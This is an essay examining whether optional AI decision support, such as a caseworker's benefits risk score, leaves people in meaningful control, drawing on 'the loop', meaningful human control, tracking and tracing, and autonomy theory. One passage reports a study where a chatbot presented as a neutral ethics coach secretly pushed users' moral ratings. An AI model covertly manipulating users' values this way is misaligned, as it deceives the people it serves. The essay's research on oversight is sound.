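# Does voluntary AI decision support keep people in control of consequential decisions?

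## What "voluntary", "control" and "consequential" mean here

AI decision support is software that gives a score, ranking, recommendation or argument to a person, who then makes the decision. Judges, doctors, benefits caseworkers and military commanders use it, and members of the public ask chatbots about their own health and money. The usual assurance is that nobody has to use the advice and that a person makes the final choice. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) makes this a rule for high-risk work, where AI should serve only as a support tool and people should make the final decision. Whether people stay in control under such a rule depends on what "voluntary" and "control" mean, and on whose choice is at issue.

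### One caseworker, three choices

Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency has to decide whether to stop a man's payments. He missed an appointment, and his bank statement shows a deposit he did not declare. She can click a button next to his file to see an AI system's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the risk that he no longer qualifies. She does not have to look at the score, and the decision goes out under her name.

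The case is invented, but the Austrian technology-assessment institute ITA reports in *When algorithms decide on social welfare* (2025) that benefit decisions in Europe often rest on algorithmic risk assessment and on profiles of citizens. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on welfare automation, found systems ranging from fixed decision trees to predictive risk scores and large language models.

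Use is voluntary if the person concerned could decline it without serious penalty. In the benefits office, that definition applies to three choices. The agency chose to install the tool. The caseworker chooses whether to consult it and whether to follow it. The claimant chooses whether to consent to its use on his file.

Suppose the agency compared several products, bought this one, and could drop it next year, but its managers count every decision that departs from the score and ask for a written justification each time. The agency acted freely, but the caseworker faces extra work and scrutiny whenever she disagrees with the score. If a ministry instead orders every benefits office to install the tool, but nobody checks whether caseworkers open it, she can ignore it without consequence, though her agency had no say. The claimant has no real choice in either case. He may have ticked a box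 accepting "automated analysis", but on a form he had to complete to get any money. Refusing would have meant losing his income, so his consent was not voluntary, however free the agency and the caseworker were. An agency could also give claimants a choice but not caseworkers, by offering any claimant who objects a prompt review by someone who never sees the score, while requiring caseworkers to open it on every other file.

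Consulting the score and following it are also separate choices. A caseworker who never opens the score may face no consequences. Once she opens it and sees 87, the system may have a record that she saw it, and she will have to explain herself if she keeps paying and the claim turns out to be bad. An override, meaning a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, can therefore be harder for her than never looking at the score.

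Sometimes the decision-maker (the person with authority to decide) is also the decision subject (the person the decision is about). Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to accept her surgeon's offer to replace her knee. By choosing to consult the chatbot, she also consents to its use on her case. This removes much of the difficulty about consent, because she can stop using the chatbot without anyone cutting off her income. But a company decided how the chatbot answers medical questions, and she had no part in that. If the chatbot supplied both the considerations and their weights, it is also unclear whether the decision is hers in substance. And unless she takes the advice to her surgeon, nobody else can catch a bad answer before she signs the consent form.

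Both decisions are consequential, meaning they have serious or hard-to-reverse effects on someone's life, liberty, health, income or opportunities. How serious the effects are depends partly on the person. If an agency stops payments by mistake in February and pays the arrears in March, a claimant with savings may hardly notice, but another may have been evicted in the meantime, which the arrears don't undo.

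### Decision support, solely automated decisions and "the loop"

If the agency set its software to stop payments whenever the score passed 80 and to send the letter without anyone reading the file, this would be a solely automated decision, the term in data protection law for a decision made without meaningful human involvement. The model and the score could be the same ones the caseworker sees, and the only difference would be what a person does between the score and the letter.

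That difference matters because safeguards written for solely automated decisions do not cover decision support. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* gives an example from the Department for Work and Pensions, the British benefits ministry, which has a tool that matches medical information in claims for ESA, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. The department says that an agent reviews the case after the tool has offered a match, and that the agent decides. But in its own risk assessment, the department concedes that agents might simply accept the suggestion, which would make their part in the decision less meaningful. This concern does not show how often agents do so, but it comes from a department that has reason to play the problem down.

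Engineers and officials have an older vocabulary for the place of people in automated processes, "the loop". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, follows it back to 1965, when M. J. Pedelty, in a review of artificial intelligence for NASA, sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. By 2012 there were three positions. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), defined them for robotic weapons:

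- With a human *in* the loop, the robot selects targets and delivers force only on a human command.
- With a human *on* the loop, it acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- With a human *out of* the loop, it acts without any human input or interaction.

In the benefits office, the caseworker is a human in the loop if payments stop only when she orders it. She is on the loop if they stop on Friday unless she intervenes. She is out of the loop if they stop and she finds out afterwards, when the claimant calls.

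Decision support puts a human in the loop by definition, so the label can't be used to tell good arrangements from bad ones. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, grants that the idea suits isolated and well-defined decision cycles but wants the Department of Defense to give it up, and one of his reasons also applies to civilian offices. He argues that a person's position depends on how the analyst defines the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping speed and distance. Likewise, the caseworker is in the loop for stopping payments. But if the same score also determined which forty of four thousand files reached her desk, no human was in the loop for that selection, and she may not know it happened.

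DiNapoli also complains that a person can count as "in the loop" regardless of the quality of their review. A caseworker who clicks through forty files before lunch counts just as much as one who spends an hour on a single file. Human Rights Watch had already faced a version of this problem with weapons that have a human "on the loop". It classed them as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop.

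### How "meaningful human control" arose and spread

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the same dissatisfaction. In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". But a 2011 doctrine note from his own ministry had described an unmanned aircraft that fires based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" away, and as legal provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. *Killer Robots*, published that April by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, compared the promise with the doctrine note. It argued that a commitment to "human control" alone rules out very little, because some human always sets some parameters of a mission.

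Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks. Operators and planners would need adequate information on the target area, on why a given object was proposed as a target, and on the likely effects. A human would have to take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the outcome. A caseworker would pass a civilian version of this test if she opened the file, understood why the score was high, ordered the stop herself and could later defend it.

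Diplomats took up the phrase within a year but used it less precisely. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that many states had welcomed the phrase at a UN expert meeting in May 2014, but that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks". That left it unclear whether people had to control the weapon, certain of its functions, or each use of it. Some took "control" to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, others that the design is reliable enough not to need an operator for those decisions. UNIDIR did not think this vagueness ruled the phrase out, since the law of war already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

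There was more agreement on what falls short. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) told delegates that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in any substantive sense. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) then set out a philosophical theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Tracing requires its outcomes to lead back to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave experts two more years to draft an instrument on these weapons without deciding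 whether it will bind anyone, and that the Red Cross repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

By then the phrase had long been used outside warfare. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on system design, applies it to AI-based hiring and automated vehicles, and critics of automation in public services, including Computer Weekly, ask whether the official in the loop has any "meaningful" involvement. In medicine, *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) found 42 texts from 2016 to 2021 that used the term. Of these, 28 gave it only a paragraph or two, and 124 of the 168 passages analysed mentioned no purpose for such control. Where authors named the people in control, they named clinicians 25 times and patients 5 times. In benefits agencies too, "human control" may well mean the caseworker's control and hardly ever the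 claimant's.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026), a recent medical paper, sets further requirements, including a ban on forced automation and the preservation of clinical authority. These come close to making the clinician's freedom to decline part of control itself. In the sense that fits all these fields, "meaningful human control" means enough control that the outcome reflects human reasons and a person can fairly be held responsible for it.

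### Who signs and who decides

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. The caseworker has formal authority over every file, but the score has real authority over the files she has no time to read.

In their model, a superior has the right to choose among projects and a subordinate recommends one. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and a higher *E* takes more effort. The subordinate learns it with probability *e*. The superior picks the project she prefers if she is informed. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, because a project she chose without information might be worse. He therefore has real authority in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases, though he never has formal authority.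 If a caseworker takes the superior's place and studies one file in five, and a risk score takes the subordinate's place and gives a usable recommendation on nine files in ten, the score determines 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the decisions the caseworker signs.

The superior's expected payoff is

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

where *B* is the value to her of her preferred project, *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. A small increase in *E* gains her (1 − *αe*)*B*, before the cost. The better informed the subordinate is, and the closer his interests are to hers, the less it pays her to look for herself. With *α* and *e* both at 0.9, studying the file is worth about a fifth of what it would be worth with no adviser at all. Good advice therefore drains real authority faster than bad advice, and nobody has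 to be careless for this to happen.

Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, and a risk score has no interests of its own. But *α* still has a counterpart, which is how closely what the score predicts matches what the caseworker has to decide. A score that predicts overpayments in general may be a poor guide to whether this man is entitled to money this month. In their analysis, overload and urgency also shift real authority to the subordinate, and a caseworker with forty files faces both. Their argument that real authority encourages a subordinate's initiative does not transfer, because a risk score has no initiative.

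Deferring to a good score can thus be sensible, but automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. The caseworker shows this bias if she stops the payments because the score is 87, even though a letter in the file fully explains the undeclared deposit. Sensible deference and automation bias look the same in the agency's statistics, which record only that she agreed with the score.

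### Where the views part

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about the caseworker. Some hold that she is in control as long as she can ignore the score without serious penalty, and that how she uses that freedom is up to her. Others think that a right to refuse is not enough, because the whole arrangement must also respond to the right human reasons and someone in it must understand it well enough to answer for the result. Sceptics conclude from how institutions behave that human approval is often a formality, and may do little besides supply a person to blame. Another argument is that an optional aid becomes hard to refuse once everyone else uses it, and that it serves some people much better than others.

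The disagreement is partly about whether control depends on what the caseworker could have done or on what she did, and whether to judge it at the moment she decides or across the design, training and workload that led to her decision. It is also about whether her freedom to refuse the score helps a claimant who has no such freedom, and whether that freedom lasts once refusing has become unusual. If the score is right more often than she is, there is also the question of how many more wrong decisions to accept in order to keep her in control.

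## The view that freedom to ignore the advice is enough

On the most permissive view of control, a person who can ignore advice without serious penalty controls the decision, whether or not she follows the advice. If the caseworker may leave the score unopened, or continue the payments after seeing a score of 87, then stopping them is her own act. The same would be true if a colleague had glanced at the file and told her it looked bad, and holders of this view see no relevant difference between the colleague's remark and the score.

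### The comparison with human advisers

Patients routinely follow doctors, clients follow lawyers and companies rely on auditors. As Lange (2025) points out in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, they often understand few or none of the expert's reasons. A pharmacist who looks up a dose in a reference book remains in control of the prescription. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, conclude that the considerations about autonomy are the same for human and artificial advisers. Their example is Theodore, who wants to invest his retirement savings well but doesn't want to learn how investing works. He leaves most of the decisions to an adviser he trusts, and accepts that he will stay a poor investor so that he has time for things he finds more rewarding. Erler and Müller think he deserves no criticism, whether the adviser is a person or a program.

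Theodore is risking his own money, though. A caseworker who saves time by relying on the score for hard cases is risking the claimant's income, and the claimant gets none of the time saved. So the comparison works best when the person deciding is also the person affected. In the benefits office, it shows at most that the caseworker is still in control.

Supporters of this view also argue that good advice helps people act on their own aims. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, begin with the example of someone who cares about the environment and wants to recycle an empty cup. She doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of each bin go, so she often picks the wrong bin. Similarly, shoppers who want free-range eggs rely on the pictures on the box. Freedom to choose does little to help these people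 act on their values, because they lack the information they need. If control means that outcomes reflect a person's own reasons, then someone who turns down good advice may end up with less control.

### What autonomy consists of

This rests on a philosophical account of autonomy, or self-government. Prunkl (2022) divides autonomy into two parts in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are her own and do not come from manipulation or other distorting influences. Agency means that she can act on them, which requires real options that matter to her life. AI can damage authenticity through manipulation or deception, and it can damage agency by closing off opportunities or eroding a person's competence to decide.

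An optional score gives the caseworker no new values, and she can still decide either way, so it seems to leave both parts alone. But Prunkl adopts a test of authenticity from the philosopher John Christman, under which a decision is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. Prunkl therefore says that watching what users do cannot settle whether a system manipulates them. Someone has to ask whether they endorse their decisions once they have had a chance to think. An agency that knows only how often its caseworkers agree with the score has not run this test.

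Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that autonomy requires more than the freedom to ignore advice. They count five components: the capacity for self-determination, the duties this capacity places on others, the respect others actually show, self-respect, and the exercise of the capacity. Money, legal protection, information and other outside resources are preconditions. One part of their account favours the view that freedom to ignore the advice is enough. Anyone whose capacity for self-determination is above a threshold has the full right to run her own life, even if a cleverer adviser would run it better.

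The requirement that people exercise their capacity for autonomy counts against this view. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that someone who has the capacity and never uses it lacks part of autonomy, and they follow Kant in counting blind obedience to authority as being ruled by something other than oneself. By this standard, a caseworker who could override the score but never considers doing so is not fully autonomous. A defender can answer that deciding to rely on an adviser is itself an exercise of autonomy. That answer is convincing for Theodore, who thought about what he was giving up, but less so for someone who fell into the habit without deciding to.

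### Advisers on moral questions

Philosophers have also designed AI advisers for moral questions rather than investments, and these are supposed to leave the user in charge. In Giubilini and Savulescu's design, the software applies principles that the user chooses. A user looking for a restaurant might say that she cares about animal welfare. If she cannot state her principles, the software asks what she thinks is right in various situations and infers rules from her answers. She could also pick a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts for people who want to be good Catholics but are unsure what that requires. The software then gathers the relevant facts, such as how each restaurant's suppliers treat their animals, and ranks the options by how well they comply with her principles. Its advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to go there", and she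 can follow or ignore it.

Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser works from the user's values, but a panel of moral experts would build in filters, for example against advice to kill or steal. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that killing or stealing is occasionally justified, and say that users should know the adviser can't help in such cases.

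In this design, rejecting the advice can help users refine their moral views. A committed utilitarian might learn from the adviser that her principles require her to give half her income to charity. She could decide to give a third, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Either way, she has adjusted her principles and judgments to fit each other, which philosophers call reaching reflective equilibrium. This is partly why Giubilini and Savulescu claim that the adviser would enhance autonomy as well as respect it.

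Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that the user is still too passive. She need not understand how the advice follows from her values, so if the machine broke down she might decide no better than before. She is also unlikely to revisit her values once a machine she considers reliable is using them to advise her. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) adds that such an adviser risks becoming an echo chamber for the user's moral views. Giubilini and Savulescu have since moved closer to the critics. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, which they wrote with others, says that proposals of this kind, including their own, overlooked how often people change their values or cannot state them.

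Lara and Deckers's alternative is an assistant that asks questions and leaves the conclusion to the user. Say a woman has decided to move her father into a care home because he will be safer there. The assistant would do six things:

- check the facts, such as whether people like him really have fewer accidents in care homes;
- ask what she means by "safer";
- look for faults in her reasoning, for example if she argued last week that his own wishes should come first;
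- tell her if her view departs sharply from common moral opinion;
- warn her if she is too tired to decide well;
- help her carry out whatever she decides.

The user gives both the first answer and the last. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* later expanded the idea into a conversational bot called SocrAI. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* takes Giubilini and Savulescu's model as the starting point for a system made of several language models.

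But questions can also steer people. *AI Moral Enhancement*, a commentary on the Socratic assistant, notes that the assistant's check against common opinion introduces moral content while presenting it as neutral knowledge. A stronger example comes from a 2026 study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, in which researchers told a chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". Users first rated an immoral act from 1 to 9 and, as with the Socratic assistant, also made the final judgment. But the chatbot had hidden instructions to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down, partly through questions and comparisons.

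Lara and Deckers would reject hidden instructions. But they expect their assistant to influence people more than any human discussion partner, because people trust machines that have a good record. They also suggest that giving the assistant a "personality" like the user's would increase that trust. They present this as an advantage, though it fits poorly with their assurance that the assistant does not threaten autonomy.

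### Help as a larger set of options

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give a more exact account of what it means to help someone, which also yields the neatest argument for the permissive view. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. A person's freedom is the set

$$Q=\{\,b : b=f(x;\,s,\,c)\ \text{for some available } x \text{ and } f\,\}$$

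Here *x* is her resources, including information; *c* is her characteristics, such as eyesight or the ability to read; *s* is the conditions of her society, such as whether there is a library nearby; and *f* is a way of using the resources. Each *b* is a combination of things she could do and be. Her *real* freedom, *Q*\*, contains only the combinations that keep her above a minimum in basic matters such as health and control over her environment. The function *v* rates each combination against each of her considered goals. *M*(*Q*, *v*) is the set of her best available lives, meaning the combinations for which no alternative in *Q* is better on one goal and at least as good on the others.

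A new gadget gives its user a weak benefit if it improves *Q* only as judged by her passing preferences, as a voice-controlled speaker does for most people. The benefit is meaningful if the gadget improves her real freedom or the best lives available to her. London and Heidari give the example of a meal planner that lets an older person with early cognitive decline keep shopping and cooking for herself.

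They also set two minimum conditions for treating someone permissibly. Her real freedom must not become empty, and for every life in *M*(*Q*, *v*), the new set *Q*′ must contain one at least as good by her own values:

$$\forall b\in M(Q,v)\ \ \exists b'\in Q'\ :\ v(b')\succeq v(b)$$

An optional aid that adds choices and removes none passes both tests. Everything in *Q* is still in *Q*′, so each *b* can serve as its own *b*′, and real freedom cannot shrink. The person's eventual choice doesn't affect this result, because London and Heidari assess the options she has before choosing.

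The argument holds only if *s* and *c* stay the same. If a caseworker who always uses the score forgets how to assess a file, *c* has changed, and "decide well without the score" drops out of her set although nobody forbade it. If her agency cuts staff because the score saves time, *s* has changed. London and Heidari treat both as fixed at the moment of choice and leave longer-term effects aside. They do warn that relying on a system for things central to one's life makes a person vulnerable to its faults and increases the harm those faults can do.

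Each person also has their own set of options. London and Heidari apply their model to people who never use the software, such as job-seekers filtered out by a screening program. A caseworker's options can grow while a claimant's shrink, so the caseworker's freedom to ignore the score does not show that the claimant has lost nothing.

Another of their examples suggests that freedom to ignore the machine is not always necessary for control. A person who knows she sends regrettable messages when drunk can install software that blocks them. She cannot override it while drunk, but she chose the restriction herself, for a limited purpose, and it serves her considered goals.

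### Deferring while staying alert

People who may ignore advice still need to know when to do so. One answer, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that the output of a reliably superior system should replace the user's own reasons. The argument is that if the system has a better track record than the user, she lowers her accuracy by mixing in her own judgment.

Suppose that the score is right on 90 files in 100 and the caseworker on 80, and that their errors are independent. They disagree on 26 files, of which the score is right on 18 and she is right on 8. If she always follows her own view, 80 decisions are right. If she always follows the score, 90 are. If she could override the score on only the 8 files where she is right and it is wrong, 98 would be right. Freedom to override can therefore help claimants a good deal, provided she can tell those 8 files from the other 18. If she settles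 the disagreements by tossing a coin, she gets about 85 right, which is fewer than if she had always followed the score.

Lange rejects preemptionism in favour of deference with conditions. He thinks the user should defer unless the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or she has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not consider. A letter in the file that explains the undeclared deposit would be such a reason. When no warning sign appears, this is much the same as preemptionism, so the conditions make little difference unless she notices the signs. Lange also accepts that few current systems meet his standard for deference. The closest are narrow tools such as medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation and give doctors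 a way to second-guess odd results.

### Objections and replies

A person can reject only the advice she sees, and whoever builds the adviser decides what she sees. If a patient is shown only three treatments, being free to refuse them does not help her if she would have wanted a fourth. Erler and Müller accept that a company might program an AI adviser to favour its own interests or those of its business partners. London and Heidari count it as deception to steer someone to an option by controlling the information available to her, and Prunkl warns that people may adapt their preferences to the options a recommender shows them.

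Human advisers also filter options, and a surgeon may think first of the operations he performs. Erler and Müller propose using the existing remedies for bad human advice, such as reviews and certification, and report that certification has begun in Norway's financial sector. They also want every recommendation to come with a detailed justification. These measures would catch much dishonest advice. They do less about omissions, because a justification covers only the options on the list, and even an honest developer has to leave some out. Reviews also mainly help whoever chooses the product, and in the benefits office neither the caseworker nor the claimant does.

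Even a user who sees everything may be unable to judge it. Lange observes that human experts reveal their failures by hesitating, contradicting themselves or breaking the rules of their field, whereas AI systems lack such clear signs. Users may also assume that a system with a good record has already taken account of what they know. If the caseworker assumes this, the letter will not seem worth raising.

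The reply is that patients cannot check their doctors' reasoning either. They rely on qualifications, results and second opinions, and checking for most of Lange's warning signs requires no more than that. This is a good answer when somebody has measured the system on similar cases and told the user the result, but not for the woman asking a chatbot about her knee, who has no such record. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes users who repeatedly asked whether their spending, dating or career choices were acceptable, received firm verdicts, and answered "you're right" and "I'll do it". They could have closed the window, but the study describes them as adopting the AI's standards without moral reasoning of their own.

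The objection about moral skill comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Green credits in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*. Green defines moral deskilling as losing the skill of making moral decisions for lack of experience and practice. If people learn to judge fairly by practising, someone who hands over the hard cases will get worse at judging them.

Erler and Müller answer that people needn't value every skill, as Theodore shows, but they concede that morality is different. Someone who always deferred on serious moral choices, and could only repeat the device's reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of himself. They consider the reply that an adviser he always carries and trusts becomes part of his mind, so that its reasoning is his own. They note that this theory is controversial. It also requires him to accept the adviser's output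 more or less automatically, which Lange tells users not to do. Erler and Müller put more weight on advisers that ask questions, and on the user's freedom to override other advisers after thinking about their reasons.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) offers a more hopeful reply, suggesting that delegating technical tasks could free people to develop judgment and character. It also raises the concern that people will always delegate the same narrow task first and lose that skill, and it identifies no surefire remedy. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that it is easier to use AI to act as if one were more intelligent than to be truly enhanced by it.

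There is little evidence on moral skill. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most of the literature is conceptual or narrative, so both the worry about moral skill and the hope for it still rest mostly on argument. Researchers have measured the loss of technical skills, such as those of doctors, more directly. Still, this objection is the most difficult of the three for the permissive view, because knowing when to override the advice is a skill that needs practice.

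### What the view predicts

If freedom to ignore advice is enough to keep people in control, they should depart from bad advice more often than from good advice. In the invented example, the caseworker's overrides should fall mainly on the 8 files where the score is wrong and she is right, and seldom on the 18 where the score is right and she is wrong. A high override rate would be weak evidence of control, since she could reach it by disagreeing at random. Researchers can test this by planting errors in the advice and comparing the decisions of people who receive it with those of people who receive none.

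People should also remain able to refuse the AI's advice. After several years of using the tool, a caseworker should still be able to assess a file without it, and should face no heavier penalty for doing so than when it was introduced.

A defender of this view could give up both predictions and still hold that a person who freely follows bad advice has made her own decision. That is a respectable position in the case of Theodore's savings. But an agency that took it could no longer tell claimants that the caseworker's freedom to ignore a score protects them when the score is wrong.

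## The view that control needs more than freedom to refuse

Suppose the benefits office could run in two ways. In the first, the caseworker has eight files a day, about an hour for each. The agency has taught her that the software uses bank and appointment records but does not process letters. Her screen lists the records that raised the score, and she can phone the claimant. In the second, she has eighty files a day, about six minutes for each. She sees only the score, and nobody has told her what the software leaves out. In both cases, she may choose not to open the score or decide against it, and nobody will penalise her or ask her to explain.

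She is equally free to ignore the score in both offices, so if that freedom were enough for control, she would have equal control in both. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, she does not, because control depends on the whole arrangement of people, software and rules, and on what it would have done if the facts had been different.

### Processes that respond to reasons

The theory grew out of a debate about free will. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza tried to explain how people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. They argued that a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it, which means that the process leading to the action responds to reasons and is her own.

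A decision process responds to reasons if a person using it would recognise strong reasons for acting differently, and act on them, in a broad enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic man who sees that someone in the street needs help, but cannot make himself go out, does not meet this condition. A process is a person's own if she understands that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. Someone acting under brainwashing does not meet this second condition. But a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision.

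Fischer and Ravizza judge control by how the actual decision process works, and they consider alternative situations only to find that out. They do not require that the person could have brought about a different outcome. This focus on the process is their main departure from the permissive view. A caseworker may have every right to reject a score and still decide by a process that would give the same answer whatever was in the file.

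### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat software as part of the process by which people act. Their tracking condition requires the whole decision-making system, including its operators and interfaces, to respond demonstrably to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.

They take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, some viewers leave a Wimbledon final for a coffee while Federer is beating Nadal. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewers come back, see him serving for the match and switch off, and he later wins this year's final too. Their belief that he won is true and they had good grounds for it, but for Nozick they don't know it, because they would have believed the same if he had lost.

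Similarly, software can be right almost every time while relying on something irrelevant. One image classifier separated photos of wolves from photos of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits score could fail in the same way if claimants in one district missed appointments because a bus route closed. The software might give high scores to everyone who lives there, and its overall accuracy might still look good.

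Whether a system tracks the facts also depends on who uses it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a fuel gauge that always shows 10% too much. It works for a crew that knows about the error but misleads a new crew that doesn't. An agency can also make tracking easier by limiting the situations a system has to handle. For example, a city could give self-driving cars their own lanes.

The theory leaves open whose reasons count. They may be those of designers or legislators. Liu and Xu stress that this indirect control often runs through chains of people, and that tracking is not value neutral. Someone has to decide whether a benefits system should respond to the minister's wish to save money, the caseworker's sense of fairness or the claimant's need. Control also does not guarantee good results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count an indiscriminate weapon as under meaningful human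 control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, because it does what she wants and she is clearly to blame. An agency that set out to deter claims could be in control in the same sense.

### Tracing

A person can be responsible for harm because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to everyone who designs, deploys or uses a system. They require at least one of these people to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may fairly hold that person responsible for its effects.

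The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing requirement. Suppose the developers know that the software does not process letters but assume that caseworkers will read them. The caseworkers know that they answer for decisions but assume that the score covers the whole file. Each group meets only one part, and nobody is well placed to prevent the error. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders. They want tracing to help prevent harm as well as identify someone to blame afterwards.

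On this view, operators also have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot, for example, should make sure before take-off that he will be able to avoid a collision, and designers should make such checks possible. By this standard, the caseworker with eighty files should have asked what the score leaves out, but the agency is more at fault if it made the answer hard to get.

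The person a decision is traced to need not be the caseworker. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the theory to research, points out that the conditions need to hold for only some of the people involved. A data scientist at the agency's headquarters might be enough. This makes the theory easier to satisfy than it first appears, but the only person who understands the score may then never have seen the claimant's file.

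### Four properties for designers

The two conditions don't specify what an engineer should build. In *Meaningful human control*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four properties from them. One of their test cases is an invented hiring system. Applicants record video interviews, and software uses their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice to score them on traits such as creativity. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

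The system needs an explicit domain of use. Makers of self-driving cars already specify the conditions in which the automation should work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits, so the domain covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. In hiring, that might include the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves. These aims can conflict, and the domain's boundaries will stay blurred, so people must be able to judge when a case falls outside it.

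People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. For example, an employer and the software assess different things if the employer takes teamwork to mean helping colleagues but the software in effect measures smiling.

Responsibility has to match authority and ability, in this order:

$$\text{responsibility}\;\le\;\text{authority}\;\le\;\text{ability}$$

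People should be held responsible only for what they have authority over, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. Being able to control something requires time and information as well as skill. A manager may have the final say on hiring, but if he only signs off on the software's recommendations, he may lose the ability to use that authority.

Finally, explicit links must connect what the software does to people who are aware of their responsibility. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about its design or use should know at the time that they are responsible for that decision. It should also be easy to trace any result back to the human decisions that led to it, which requires good records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

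### The same freedom in two offices

The claimant with a score of 87 might have a letter in his file showing that the undeclared deposit was his sister repaying a loan. With eight files a day, the caseworker would see that the deposit raised the score, find the letter and keep paying him, but she would stop the payments if there were no letter. With eighty files a day, she would stop them whether or not the letter was there.

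| | Eight files a day | Eighty files a day |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The letter changes the outcome | The outcome is the same with or without the letter |
| Tracing | She knows what the score leaves out and that she answers for the decision | She knows that she answers for the decision; only the developers know what the score leaves out |
| Domain of use | Written rules tell her to set the score aside when a letter disputes the records | No rules say where the score applies |
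| Compatible representations | She reads 87 as an estimate from bank and appointment records | She reads 87 as a verdict on the whole file |
| Responsibility, authority and ability | She answers for the decision, has the power to make it and has time to investigate | She answers for the decision and has the power to make it, but has no time to investigate |
| Links to aware people | The log shows who set the score's limits, what she saw and why she decided as she did | The log shows only that she stopped the payments |

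She could have refused the score in both offices, but that freedom helped the claimant in only one of them. If the agency instead required her to open the score on every file but left her the hour, the training and the final decision, her use would no longer be voluntary, yet she would lose little control.

The eighty-file office could also pass without any change to the caseworker's own work. A colleague might check every file that contains a letter before payments stop, and a manager who understands the score might answer for the results. The office as a whole would then take the letters into account, although the caseworker's part would be close to a formality.

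### When the reasons do not settle the choice

Even a system that responds to reasons may respond to the wrong ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system can track immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to track deeper ones. In the eighty-file office, the score serves the caseworker's immediate aim of getting through her files but may do little for the law's aim of paying people who are entitled. In *Reasons for meaningful human control* (2022), Herman Veluwenkamp argues that systems must track normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, rather than motivating reasons, which are the ones people act on.

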